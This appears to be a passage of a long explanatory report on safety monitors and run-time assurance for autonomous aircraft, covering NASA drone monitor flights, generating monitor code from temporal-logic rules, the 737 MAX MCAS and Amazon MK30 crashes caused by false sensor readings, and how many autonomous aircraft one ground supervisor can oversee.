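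The team had to determine afterward which computer had issued the command. At that moment the monitor was recommending no change, while the autopilot had reported a critical status and a ground-station failsafe. The autopilot acted first and nothing went wrong, but on another flight the two computers might issue different commands within a second of each other. The simple priority list covers only the monitor's own recommendations.

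Near the end of the flight, the battery monitor detected low charge and called for an immediate landing. The ground operator confirmed that the battery was low. The pilot flew the drone back to the launch area by hand instead of letting it land where it was. The alert was useful, but an immediate landing was unnecessary because the battery still had enough charge for the return. A monitor for city flights could first send the drone to an assigned landing place and order an immediate landing only if the battery ran lower.

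### What the flights left untested

Ancel and colleagues concluded that the virtual city gave good verification results but didn't achieve full validation. Verification means checking that the system does what its designers specified, and validation means checking that the specification meets the real need. The flights showed that the software could run on board, produce an output at least once a second and change the autopilot's mode almost immediately in nearly all cases.

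The virtual buildings were generated from the monitor's own map, so the flights didn't test the monitor with an outdated map. Because the crowds were also virtual, the flights couldn't show whether the population estimates were right.

The assumed wind had a large effect on the results. The team entered a constant wind of 8 meters per second from the east, and the software treated anything above 5 as high. That alone raised the likelihood of losing control to at least 10 percent, so crossing from an empty area into a crowded one was enough to trigger a response. This let the team test the response without damaging a motor in flight. A drone that really lost control on one in ten windy flights would be unfit to fly, so the 10 percent works as a ranking rather than a measured failure rate.

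The largest gap in the evidence arose because the pilot usually took over soon after the monitor changed the autopilot's mode. Run-time assurance depends on the backup action being safe from the switch onward, but Ancel and colleagues say they did not intend to test how well the autopilot performed after the mode change. The flights therefore show that the drone started to hover, divert or land on command, but provide little evidence about how those maneuvers would have ended.

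The backup also depended on the autopilot that the monitor was supposed to guard against. The monitor could only select one of that autopilot's existing modes, none of which would help if the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft. A full version would need a separate, highly assured controller. The F-16 system could fly its own recovery maneuver.

Moore and colleagues analyze two of the connected flights in detail and summarize seven more. They count three hazards that the team tested with active responses. The team tested other hazards, such as lost navigation, in simulation or with the monitor disconnected. The reports don't give a rate of false alarms or missed hazards. Even if all 54 connected flights had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as one flight in 18 at 95 percent confidence. No practical number of flights would bring that upper limit near one in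 a billion.

Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) argue in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that monitoring, testing and mathematical proof have all had some effect on autonomous systems, but that their success is difficult to measure. They propose a concept called assurance efficacy to address this problem. For the Langley monitor, a useful measure would have to include how often a response left the aircraft and the people below better off, which the 2021–2023 flights couldn't establish.

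### Turning a safety rule into code

Engineers can reduce the need for flight tests by writing the monitor's rules in mathematical form and generating its code from them. The Langley team used Copilot, a NASA tool, to develop the program that checks whether the autopilot can carry out a command. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) shows how the method works for ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous drones.

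Their example is a rule that a drone in flight must stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from another aircraft. An engineer enters it in a restricted form of English, with fixed places for the flight mode, the component, the timing and the condition. A program called FRET then translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In a simplified notation, the result is

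H (f → (h > 250 or v > 50))

Here f means that the drone is flying, h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, and the arrow means "if … then". H means "at every moment so far". If the other aircraft is 200 feet away horizontally and 80 feet higher, the drone is following the rule. If the vertical distance shrinks to 40 feet, the drone has broken it.

A statement about the past suits a monitor because the monitor has no data about the future. Checking such a statement also takes very little memory. To check whether the drone has always followed the rule, the program only has to store whether the drone had followed it up to the previous check. The simplified lines below show this in Copilot's language and then in C, which Copilot generates. They leave out the code that reads the sensors.

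```
-- Copilot
trigger "alert" (not (alwaysBeen
    (flying ==> (h > 250 || v > 50)))) []

/* C */
ok = ok && (!flying || h > 250 || v > 50);
if (!ok) alert();
```

The variable "ok" starts as true, becomes false at the first violation and stays false, so the alert continues even after the aircraft have separated. A lasting alert is useful to an investigator, but an operator may want to know only whether the drone is too close now. In that case, the engineer would leave out H and check only whether the condition holds at that moment.

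The English version of this short rule allows a distance of exactly 250 feet, but the formula requires more than 250. The difference hardly matters here, but in other rules a similar slip could reverse a decision when a value is exactly at the limit. FRET presents each formula in words and diagrams so that engineers can catch such differences.

The same logic can express rules about elapsed time. The Langley monitor treats the autopilot as failed if its regular "heartbeat" signal is missing for more than 10 seconds, a limit that allows for brief interruptions. An engineer could write the rule as f → O≤10 b, where b means that a heartbeat arrived and O≤10 means "at some moment in the last 10 seconds".

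Copilot's code uses a fixed amount of memory and takes a predictable time to run, so it shouldn't stall in flight. In 2020, Dutle and colleagues were still working on a proof that FRET translates every rule correctly, and relied on systematic tests in the meantime. Each new rule also produces new code, which somebody has to install on the drone before the flight. The team suggested preparing common rules in advance so that the operator only has to fill in the numbers.

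These tools can show that the code follows the rule, but not that 250 feet is far enough. A generated monitor only detects a violation, so engineers would still have to check any automatic response separately. In the ICAROUS design, the monitor alerts the operator, who has to return the drone to safety.

### Working alongside collision avoidance

The Langley monitor did not check for other aircraft. A drone in shared airspace would also need a detect-and-avoid system, which finds nearby traffic and steers the drone away from it. The two systems could easily issue conflicting commands. Suppose a drone is 40 feet from a building when another drone approaches at the same height. The obstacle monitor commands a hover, which would leave the drone in the other's path, while the detect-and-avoid system commands a climb.

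Giving traffic top priority would solve the problem in this example, but the climb might take the drone out of its approved airspace or toward a second aircraft. A better method would check each possible maneuver against every hazard before choosing one. ICAROUS has programs that can look for a single maneuver to resolve several conflicts. However, this gives engineers more combinations to check, and a simple monitor is easier to trust.

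In a project that began flight tests in May 2017, NASA had already flown several monitors on one aircraft, including a case where their commands conflicted. Ancel and colleagues planned simulations and flights in 2024 to coordinate the Langley monitor with a detect-and-avoid system. They were also comparing machine learning, which might better balance safety and efficiency, with fixed rules, which are easier to assure. NASA does not appear to have published results from the coordination tests. Neogi's May 2025 slides list traffic detection and avoidance among the onboard run-time assurance functions, without test results.

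More recent flights have addressed parts of the problem on larger aircraft. Under an FAA contract, the California company Reliable Robotics flew its autonomous Cessna Caravan toward other aircraft in and around the traffic pattern at Hollister airport. According to AIN's *Reliable completes detect and avoid tests near airports* (2026), the flights confirmed that the ACAS X collision avoidance software behaves differently near an airport than en route. An onboard monitor would therefore have to account for this difference, or it might override a maneuver that was correct for that airspace.

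Reliable also has a NASA contract for flights with lost radio links, detect-and-avoid encounters, and weak or missing GPS signals. I-Connect007's *NASA, Reliable Robotics Contract Advances UAS Integration Near Airports and Contingency Operations* describes a final demonstration with no pilot on board. These flights could show how an aircraft completes its response to a hazard, which the Langley pilots usually interrupted. NASA is also sponsoring an autonomous cargo project for which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2026) is developing collision avoidance and a way to keep the airspace clear below a descending aircraft. An aircraft that had to land immediately in busy airspace would need this kind of protection.

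Other researchers are working on better switching conditions. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to set when a monitor warns a test pilot to abandon a maneuver. In a simple version of this method, engineers simulate 99 maneuvers that end badly and give each a danger score at the last moment when the pilot could still recover. They then set the alarm at the fifth-lowest score. If a real dangerous maneuver resembles the simulated ones, the chance that its score will be too low to set off the alarm is at most 5 percent. Unlike the 200-second battery limit, this threshold has a stated miss rate, but that rate is reliable only if the simulation is realistic.

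A monitor can also correct the controller's command without replacing it. If the controller commands a drone to fly toward a wall at 10 meters per second and the fastest safe speed is 4, the monitor changes the command to 4. Control barrier functions are a mathematical way to find the smallest correction that keeps an aircraft in its safe set. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies them to the VISTA F-16, a research jet. With this method, the drone on flight 097 might have slowed down or steered around the first building without stopping. The Langley monitor couldn't do that because it could only switch the commercial autopilot between modes.

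## When an automated response acts on a wrong reading

An automatic safety response can itself cause an accident, an objection the National Academies raised in 2018. Run-time assurance doesn't remove the problem, because the monitor will still override a working autopilot if the monitor's sensor is wrong. A nuisance alert mostly distracts the crew, but a needless automatic response moves the aircraft or cuts its power.

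Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people, after software on each acted on a false reading from one sensor. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones switched off their motors in midair because their software had wrongly classified them as being on the ground.

### How MCAS moved the stabilizer

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that near a stall and in high-g maneuvers, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing solved this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder on the column. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the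 flaps up and at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

MCAS was a flight-control function, not a safety monitor. Boeing added it to give the control column the required feel in conditions airliners normally avoid. Its failure still matters for monitors because it had the parts of an automatic safety response: a sensor, a threshold, and an action the software took without the pilot's approval.

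The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, that sensor was a replacement miscalibrated during an earlier repair. It was off by 21 degrees, according to Keneally (2019) in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*.

The false reading set off MCAS repeatedly because the pilot's corrections reset the software. A pilot who felt the nose being pushed down could move the stabilizer back with an electric trim switch. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the angle still read high, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again five seconds later.

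MCAS also did not account for the stabilizer's current position. Suppose, in made-up units, that each command moves the stabilizer 2 units nose-down and the pilot moves it back 1.5 before releasing the switch. After six cycles, it is 3 units further nose-down than where it started. The control column moves only the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer, and the FAA found that repeated commands could move the stabilizer too far for the elevator to overcome.

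### What the crews had to work out

The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists several symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading: the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed, altitude or angle-of-attack readings disagree. The angle-of-attack alert was the most direct sign of the fault, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says Boeing had also rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light.

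The designers assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who wrote that the malfunction led to interactions the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

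Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which depended on pilots diagnosing the problem in time. It also told Boeing to work on the software, and the airplanes kept flying in the meantime. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, four months after the order. Ethiopia's investigators were still at work when the FAA wrote its summary, but the flight data showed that this crew, too, had been unable to manage the stabilizer and the other effects of the sensor failure. The FAA grounded the fleet three days after the second crash.

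The airline had an earlier opportunity to prevent the Lion Air crash. The airplane, with the replacement sensor already installed, had technical trouble on a flight on Sunday night, and the airline released it for service on Monday morning. Software that compared the two sensors' recordings overnight would probably have exposed the 21-degree error, and mechanics could have replaced the sensor before the next departure. A false alarm from such software would take some of the mechanics' time and perhaps delay a flight.

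### The redesign

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Acts on one | Compares both and won't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Can act again five seconds after the pilot releases the trim switch | Acts once, and again only after the angle of attack has returned to low |
| Authority | Adds each command to the last, with no overall limit | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column |
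| Role of the crew | Must recognize and stop the movement in time | Has procedures to follow, but safety doesn't depend on speed |

The Lion Air sensor's error was almost four times the new 5.5-degree limit. Boeing also made the disagreement alert standard. During the review, Boeing and the FAA found another, extremely unlikely computer fault that would have required pilots to react quickly. Boeing therefore added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and stops incorrect stabilizer commands.

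These rules are short, but to prove that they worked, the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review and analyzed over 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests.

### Two drones that switched off in the air

Amazon's MK30 drone has six propellers and weighs up to 82 pounds. On 16 December 2024, one was landing after a practice delivery at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, when it cut power to all its propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

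Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting on the NTSB documents, traces both crashes to lidar, a sensor that measures height by bouncing laser light off the ground. False lidar readings caused the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers, as it would after any landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The NTSB likewise said, in a statement quoted by DroneDJ (2025), that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

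Accounts differ on whether rain caused the false readings. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain and that the drones were flying in light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause doesn't mention rain either, so the update and the false altitude are much better established than the rain.

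The previous model, the MK27, had a backup that Amazon left off the MK30. Two metal prongs called squat switches stuck out underneath and were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, the MK27's software accepted that the drone had landed only if two of the three sensors agreed.

If the source described the voting rule correctly, the old system would have stopped this failure. At 217 feet neither prong would have been touching the ground, so the two prongs would have outvoted a false lidar reading two to one. Amazon calls it irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes, and says it found other ways to replicate the missing sensors. The MK30 could still be the safer drone overall, as Amazon says it is.

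Amazon suspended its drone deliveries in January 2025. It said the main reason was dust in Arizona, which could also interfere with the altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it has declined to describe how they work.

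### Crashes with other causes

Other Amazon accidents had different causes, and a better altitude check would not have prevented them.

| Date | Place | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Pendleton | Two drones collide in an engine-failure test | Collision during a test |
| December 2024 | Pendleton | Two drones cut their motors in flight | Wrong reading |
| February 2025 | Pendleton | Drone descends to avoid another and hits a cart | Avoidance maneuver toward a second obstacle |
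| October 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit a crane | Undetected obstacle |
| November 2025 | Waco, Texas | Drone clips a cable and lands itself | Undetected obstacle |
| February 2026 | Richardson, Texas | Drone apparently hits an apartment building | Not established |
| November 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | Drone hits a cable and falls on a garage | Apparently an undetected obstacle |

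In the February 2025 test, Amazon deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30's sensors correctly detected the other drone, and it descended as intended but struck the cart. According to the NTSB, the MK30 then came to rest on the ground, made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The Langley monitor had a similar weakness, since it did not check whether its response to one hazard would make another worse.

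The crane at Tolleson shows how quickly a preflight check can go out of date. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day. On 1 October 2025 they scanned it at about 6:58 and found none, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. According to the NTSB's factual report, reproduced by the independent database NTSB Reports (2025), the crane operator felt the first impact at 9:49. The second drone left Amazon's delivery center at 9:56 and hit the crane about two minutes later.

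Those seven minutes were long enough for a simple response. Amazon could have held departures in that direction as soon as it lost contact with the first drone, without knowing why the drone had crashed. An unnecessary hold would have delayed a few packages.

The two most recent crashes are still unexplained or under investigation. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) gives no cause for the Richardson crash. In Michigan, the drone struck a fiber-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The FAA and NTSB are investigating that crash. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) links it to a wider debate about the industry's growth.

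At Waco, an automatic response worked, and nobody was hurt. After the cable damaged its propellers, the drone performed what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it switches to vertical flight and uses its sensors to find a clear spot.

### Setting the trigger when the response is dangerous

A monitor can miss a real hazard or respond to one that isn't there. Making it more sensitive reduces the first kind of error and increases the second, so the best setting depends on how much harm each error does.

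Suppose engineers can choose among four trigger points for a drone's monitor. The table gives made-up results for 100,000 flights. Each missed hazard does 100 units of harm, and the last three columns give the total harm if each needless response does 1, 10 or 100 units.

| Trigger | Missed hazards | Needless responses | Total at 1 unit | Total at 10 units | Total at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
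| Very early | 1 | 400 | 500 | 4,100 | 40,100 |
| Early | 3 | 100 | **400** | 1,300 | 10,300 |
| Late | 8 | 20 | 820 | **1,000** | 2,800 |
| Very late | 20 | 2 | 2,002 | 2,020 | **2,200** |

A short hover in open air might do 1 unit of harm, an unplanned landing 10, and cutting the motors 100. As the response becomes more dangerous, the best trigger point moves from early to very late, and the monitor misses more real hazards. Even with the best trigger point, the most dangerous response results in more than five times as much total harm as the mildest one. Finding a gentler response would help more here than tuning the trigger.

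The same comparison gives a rule for a single decision. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm if nobody responds to a real hazard, R the harm that remains if the system does respond to it, and F the harm of a needless response. Doing nothing has an expected harm of pM, and responding has an expected harm of pR + (1 − p)F. Responding is better when

p > F / (F + M − R)

This formula applies when R is smaller than M, meaning the response does some good. If R is as large as M, responding never helps.

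In the Amazon shutdown, falsely detecting a landing was far more dangerous than missing one. If the software misses a real landing, the propellers keep turning on the pad for a while, but if it detects a landing at 217 feet, it destroys the drone and could kill somebody underneath. If the first error does 1 unit of harm, the second does 100, and a correct shutdown does none, the software should cut the motors only when the probability that the drone is on the ground is more than 99 percent.

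The harm of a false MCAS activation depended on how reliably pilots corrected it. Suppose that a crash does 10,000 units of harm and that a control column that is too light near a stall does 10. If crews fail to correct one false activation in 10,000, the average harm of a false activation is 1 unit, and MCAS should act whenever the angle of attack is more than about 9 percent likely to be truly high. If crews fail to correct one in ten, the average harm is 1,000 units and the threshold rises to about 99 percent. The Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about crew response were incorrect and did not fit the hazard rating Boeing had given MCAS.

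One sensor could hardly provide that much certainty. Airliners seldom fly near a stall, so a large share of the high readings can be false, as with alerts for other rare events.

### The usual remedies and their costs

Independent sensors would have helped in both cases. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly indicates a landing once in 1,000 flights, and their errors are unrelated. A drone that relies on one sensor would shut down wrongly about 1,000 times in a million flights, while one that needs two of the three to agree would do so about three times. But sensor errors can be related, as when the two MK30s failed within four minutes of each other, apparently because of the same update. A metal prong would not have given the same false reading, but a second lidar running the same software might well have.

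Extra sensors add weight and cost and can make a function less available. Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. If the two disagree on the redesigned MAX, the software switches off the Speed Trim function that includes MCAS. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, this is acceptable because pilots can fly the airplane without the function. Switching off wouldn't be acceptable for a monitor that is the aircraft's only protection against a collision, so that monitor would need a third sensor to settle the disagreement.

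Plausibility checks, which reject readings that make no physical sense, need no new hardware. An object dropped from 217 feet takes about 3.7 seconds to reach the ground, so software could reject a reading that falls from 217 feet to zero in one second. This check would not catch a reading that drifted down slowly.

A check for sudden jumps would not have been enough on the MAX, because the false angle reading persisted. The software could instead have estimated the angle from the airplane's weight and speed, which largely determine it in steady flight. But the faulty sensor can also disturb the airspeed and altitude readings on its side, which complicates the estimate. Real emergencies can also produce implausible readings, and waiting to confirm them takes time. Leaving the propellers turning for two more seconds does no harm on a landing pad, but a drone flying toward a wall at 10 meters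 per second gets 20 meters closer in that time.

Limiting an automated response's authority protects the aircraft even when every check has passed a false reading. If MCAS had been limited to a single activation and its stabilizer movement had been capped, the 737 MAX pilots could have kept control with the column alone. Leeham News argues that making a false MCAS activation harmless took only small changes.

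Amazon's software cut power all at once, but it could do so in steps, first reducing thrust slightly. A drone on the ground would stay where it was, while one in the air would start to sink, and its motion sensors would detect this in time to restore power. But every landing would take a little longer, and engineers would have another flight mode to test. Limiting an automated response also weakens it when the danger is real. The F-16 system described earlier has to roll the aircraft and pull up hard, and if it had too little authority to do so, the aircraft would hit the ground.

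A person can confirm an automated response before it happens only if there is time to wait. MCAS had to change the feel of the control column during a maneuver, which left no time for confirmation, so Boeing relied on the pilots to undo its mistakes afterward. After the redesign, pilots no longer needed to correct those mistakes quickly.

A person could easily have confirmed the MK30's landing, because leaving the propellers on for a few extra seconds is nearly harmless. Confirming every landing would be harder, because Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING. At five seconds each, that would take about 690,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of roughly 350 people, who would almost never see a false landing reading.

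Human controls can also fail. The AAIB, the UK's air accident agency, investigated a drone crash near Coventry Hospital. The drone had a remote pilot and a safety pilot with a second controller, which was still set to "disarm" at takeoff. A software bug let that setting take effect once the drone came within range, and its motors stopped in flight.

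## One person supervising several autonomous aircraft

A remote pilot who watches one drone can at least try to correct an automated mistake. But operators want each person to watch several aircraft, because staffing each aircraft with its own ground pilot costs nearly as much as putting a pilot on board. Some drone companies already do this. By November 2024, five US operators held certificates for package deliveries in which remote pilots share a larger number of drones (Saephan and Sadler, 2025, *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*). Air taxis are a harder case because they carry passengers and fly where someone has to talk to air traffic controllers.

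### The NASA and Wisk simulation

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit. It wants one ground supervisor for every three aircraft, a ratio it considers essential to an affordable service, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026). NASA is studying remote supervision partly because of growing cargo demand, operating costs and a limited supply of pilots (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*).

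Wisk (2026) announced in July that it had tested the ratio in a simulation with NASA. Engineers linked Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to NASA's full-scale airport simulator at Ames Research Center. The simulated air taxis flew set instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometers apart, alongside conventional traffic. Controllers supplied by NASA used their existing tools and procedures, and Wisk's supervisors talked to them directly.

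The exercise lasted four days, Brinkmann reported in the magazine Aerospace America. In some scenarios an aircraft had to break off its approach and land somewhere else, and at times one supervisor had to handle more than one emergency. The teams measured how quickly supervisors answered calls, how long tasks were delayed and how well supervisors understood the situation. They measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index, which covers ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, and the Bedford scale, which rates how much spare capacity a person has.

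Wisk says the simulation is evidence that one person can supervise three aircraft. But neither Wisk nor NASA appears to have published the measurements, the number of supervisors who took part, the amount of other traffic or the number of emergencies. Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated. An outsider would most want to see the results from the double emergencies, because a supervisor who copes easily with three normal flights may still respond too late to the second of two problems. Wisk hasn't said when it will try having one person supervise three real aircraft.

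### What happens as the number of aircraft grows

An older NASA experiment does have published figures for double emergencies. Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, had 15 active-duty drone pilots control one, three and five large simulated drones in separate 40-minute runs. The pilots had to send each drone to circle over assigned places for four or five minutes at a time and steer it away from other traffic when an alert sounded.

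| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to a traffic alert | 12.1 s | 15.0 s | 15.2 s |
| Conflicts in which aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Delay in returning to the route afterward | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Extra circling after a task was finished | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Three failures in 265 conflicts are too few to establish a trend, and only one came from a late response. In the other two, the pilot turned back toward the route too soon.

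When two aircraft had alerts at once, pilots dealt with the one already selected on their display and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other, compared with 15 seconds when an alert for an unselected aircraft came alone. Some didn't notice the second conflict until it became more serious and the alarm sounded again. Pilots also left drones circling for minutes because no alarm sounded when a task was finished. Overall, they kept up fairly well with problems that came with a sound, but much less well with things they had to remember.

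Talking to controllers may limit how many air taxis one person can supervise before flying them does. Saephan and Sadler used recordings from a 2022 experiment in which 12 licensed pilots made the radio calls for four or 12 simulated air taxis. A trip from San Jose to San Francisco took seven calls, and each exchange lasted about 14 seconds. With 12 aircraft, the pilots' workload ratings were near the top of the scale. Even with four, they often used a wrong call sign or frequency.

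Saephan and Sadler then modeled the pilot as a single counter serving a line of customers. If λ is the number of calls that come due per second and s is the length of a call in seconds, the share of time the pilot is busy, ρ, and the average wait before a call can start, W, are

ρ = λs and W = ρs / (1 − ρ)

The wait grows slowly at first and then very fast, because the denominator shrinks toward zero as the pilot's free time runs out. The table gives averages from 1,000 simulated half-hour sessions for each number of aircraft.

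| Aircraft | Time spent on calls | Average wait | Longest line of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 1.4 |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 2.9 |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 3.9 |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 5.3 |

Going from eight aircraft to twelve more than triples the wait. In one session with twelve, the pilot would have had to talk continuously for eleven and a half minutes. The model is optimistic because it assumes that switching between calls takes no time. By the same arithmetic, routine radio work for three aircraft would take up only about a fifth of a supervisor's time, so it probably wouldn't rule out Wisk's ratio on its own.

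A study of delivery drones found no such limit. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six pilots on a simulator from the drone company Wing, which was a partner in the research. One hour-long session aimed to keep 25 to 30 drones in the air, and the other 80 to 100. In both, crewed aircraft flew into the area and the weather turned bad. The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, eye movements and other signals. The estimates stayed mostly in the normal range and didn't differ significantly between the two fleet sizes.

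Adams and colleagues conclude that this debunks the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment had only six pilots and all of them flew the larger fleet after an hour of practice on the smaller one. Still, these pilots plainly coped with a threefold increase in drones that would have overwhelmed those in the other two experiments.

The supervisor's tasks probably explain most of the difference. Wing's drones handle most unexpected events themselves, and when the weather turned bad, the pilot was supposed to pause the whole operation, which takes one action whether 30 or 100 drones are flying. In the NASA experiments, each extra aircraft added maneuvers or radio calls. DroneLife (2026) reports a NASA working group's similar finding that communication demands affect workload and performance more than the number of drones does.

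Researchers at NASA's Langley center and the Florida Institute of Technology also doubt that the same number of vehicles per operator suits every operation. One of them, Michael Politowicz, told Aerospace America that the number depends on what the operator has to do. In January 2026, the researchers warned that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task", according to the magazine. They based this warning on operators' comments about simulations and mock displays, which are weaker evidence than a count of missed events.

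### The work that predictions create

In-time monitoring should warn a supervisor of problems earlier, but someone still has to respond to the warnings. Suppose one person is supervising three air taxis on a windy evening. Software predicts a 20 percent chance that the first will land with too little battery charge. The second will come too close to a small airplane in 50 seconds unless it turns. The third has abandoned its landing and is circling.

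The supervisor has to notice all three problems. Researchers often test this by freezing a simulation and asking questions. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising 5, 10 and 15 drones, describes questions about what the pilots had perceived, understood and expected next. A pilot may know where every aircraft is and still not realize that two of them will need the same landing pad.

The supervisor has to judge whether a predicted battery shortage is real. A wrong reading and a real shortage look the same on the screen, and nobody on board can check. Diverting the aircraft will probably prove unnecessary, but waiting for a better estimate may use up the charge needed to reach the alternative landing site. To make this choice, the supervisor needs to see the probability of a shortage and the time left to decide, not just a red or yellow mark.

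A supervisor should first help the aircraft with the least time to spare. Suppose one aircraft has a low battery and must divert within four minutes, while another must start a turn within 40 seconds to avoid traffic. Arranging the diversion takes one minute, which leaves three minutes to spare. Preparing the turn command takes 15 seconds, which leaves only 25, so the supervisor should start with the turn. But a display that colors each alert by how far it has passed a limit could easily show the battery in red and the traffic in yellow. A supervisor who spent a minute on the battery first would miss the turn.

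NASA's dashboard for fleet managers uses colors of this kind, but it is for planning before takeoff, when a few minutes rarely matter. Gujral and colleagues mention complaints of both cluttered displays and missing information in earlier work on drone operators. Their dashboard does help with one choice between aircraft, because when too many are due at a landing site, it can suggest swapping two so that the one with the more urgent mission lands first.

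Taking over an aircraft also takes time. In the experiment by Monk and colleagues, pilots had to select the aircraft in danger before they could steer it or see the traffic around it, which added two or three seconds. They wanted the display to switch automatically. That would help with a single alert, but with two at once it could replace the view a pilot was using to steer the first aircraft.

### Too much trust and too little

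People who only watch a machine gradually lose track of what it is doing and respond worse when it fails, a problem researchers call being out of the loop. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier flight simulation in which software monitored the engines while people did other tasks. Some participants took back the monitoring for ten minutes midway through the experiment, and afterward they caught significantly more of the software's errors than those who never did. Future airlines could give supervisors similar practice, presumably in a simulator.

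This problem is awkward for a supervisor with only three aircraft. Studies that Saephan and Sadler cite found that people controlling several drones perform worse when they are busy less than 40 percent of the time or more than 70 percent. Three or four air taxis would leave the supervisor below that range on a normal flight, at least as far as radio calls go. Adding aircraft would keep the supervisor alert but leave less capacity for an emergency. (Saephan and Sadler caution that the range may not apply to this kind of work.)

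Zhang and colleagues showed ten people with drone experience videos of 6 and 12 delivery drones and asked who should do each part of the job. Average workload ratings were 8.8 for 6 drones and 10.3 for 12, a difference that could be due to chance. People who trusted automation more wanted it to do more during departure, delivery and return, while workload didn't predict their answers. This suggests that making supervisors busier won't by itself make them use a tool they distrust. However, the participants only watched, and some said six drones were already too many, so the experiment is weak evidence about workload under pressure.

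Overtrust means relying on automation more than its record justifies, for instance by accepting every reroute it suggests without looking at the weather. Undertrust means ignoring it when it is right. False alerts cause undertrust and also take up time. In the radio model, a supervisor with ten aircraft is busy 68 percent of the time. If checking false alerts took another 17 percent of the supervisor's time, the average wait for everything else would rise from 30 seconds to about 80. A tool that caught a few more hazards but gave more false alerts could easily make the fleet less safe by lengthening these waits.

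### When all the aircraft need help together

Arguments for a ratio such as one supervisor to three aircraft depend on how often two aircraft need attention at the same time. Suppose each of the three aircraft needs attention 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two need it at once is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and the probability that all three do is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. Two or more therefore need attention at once about 2.8 percent of the time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

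A team can do much better by sharing aircraft. If five supervisors each keep their own three, at least one of them has two or more aircraft needing help about 13 percent of the time. If any supervisor can take any of the fifteen aircraft, the team falls short only when more than five need help at once, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. Real teams would gain less, because a supervisor needs time to understand a colleague's flight before taking it over.

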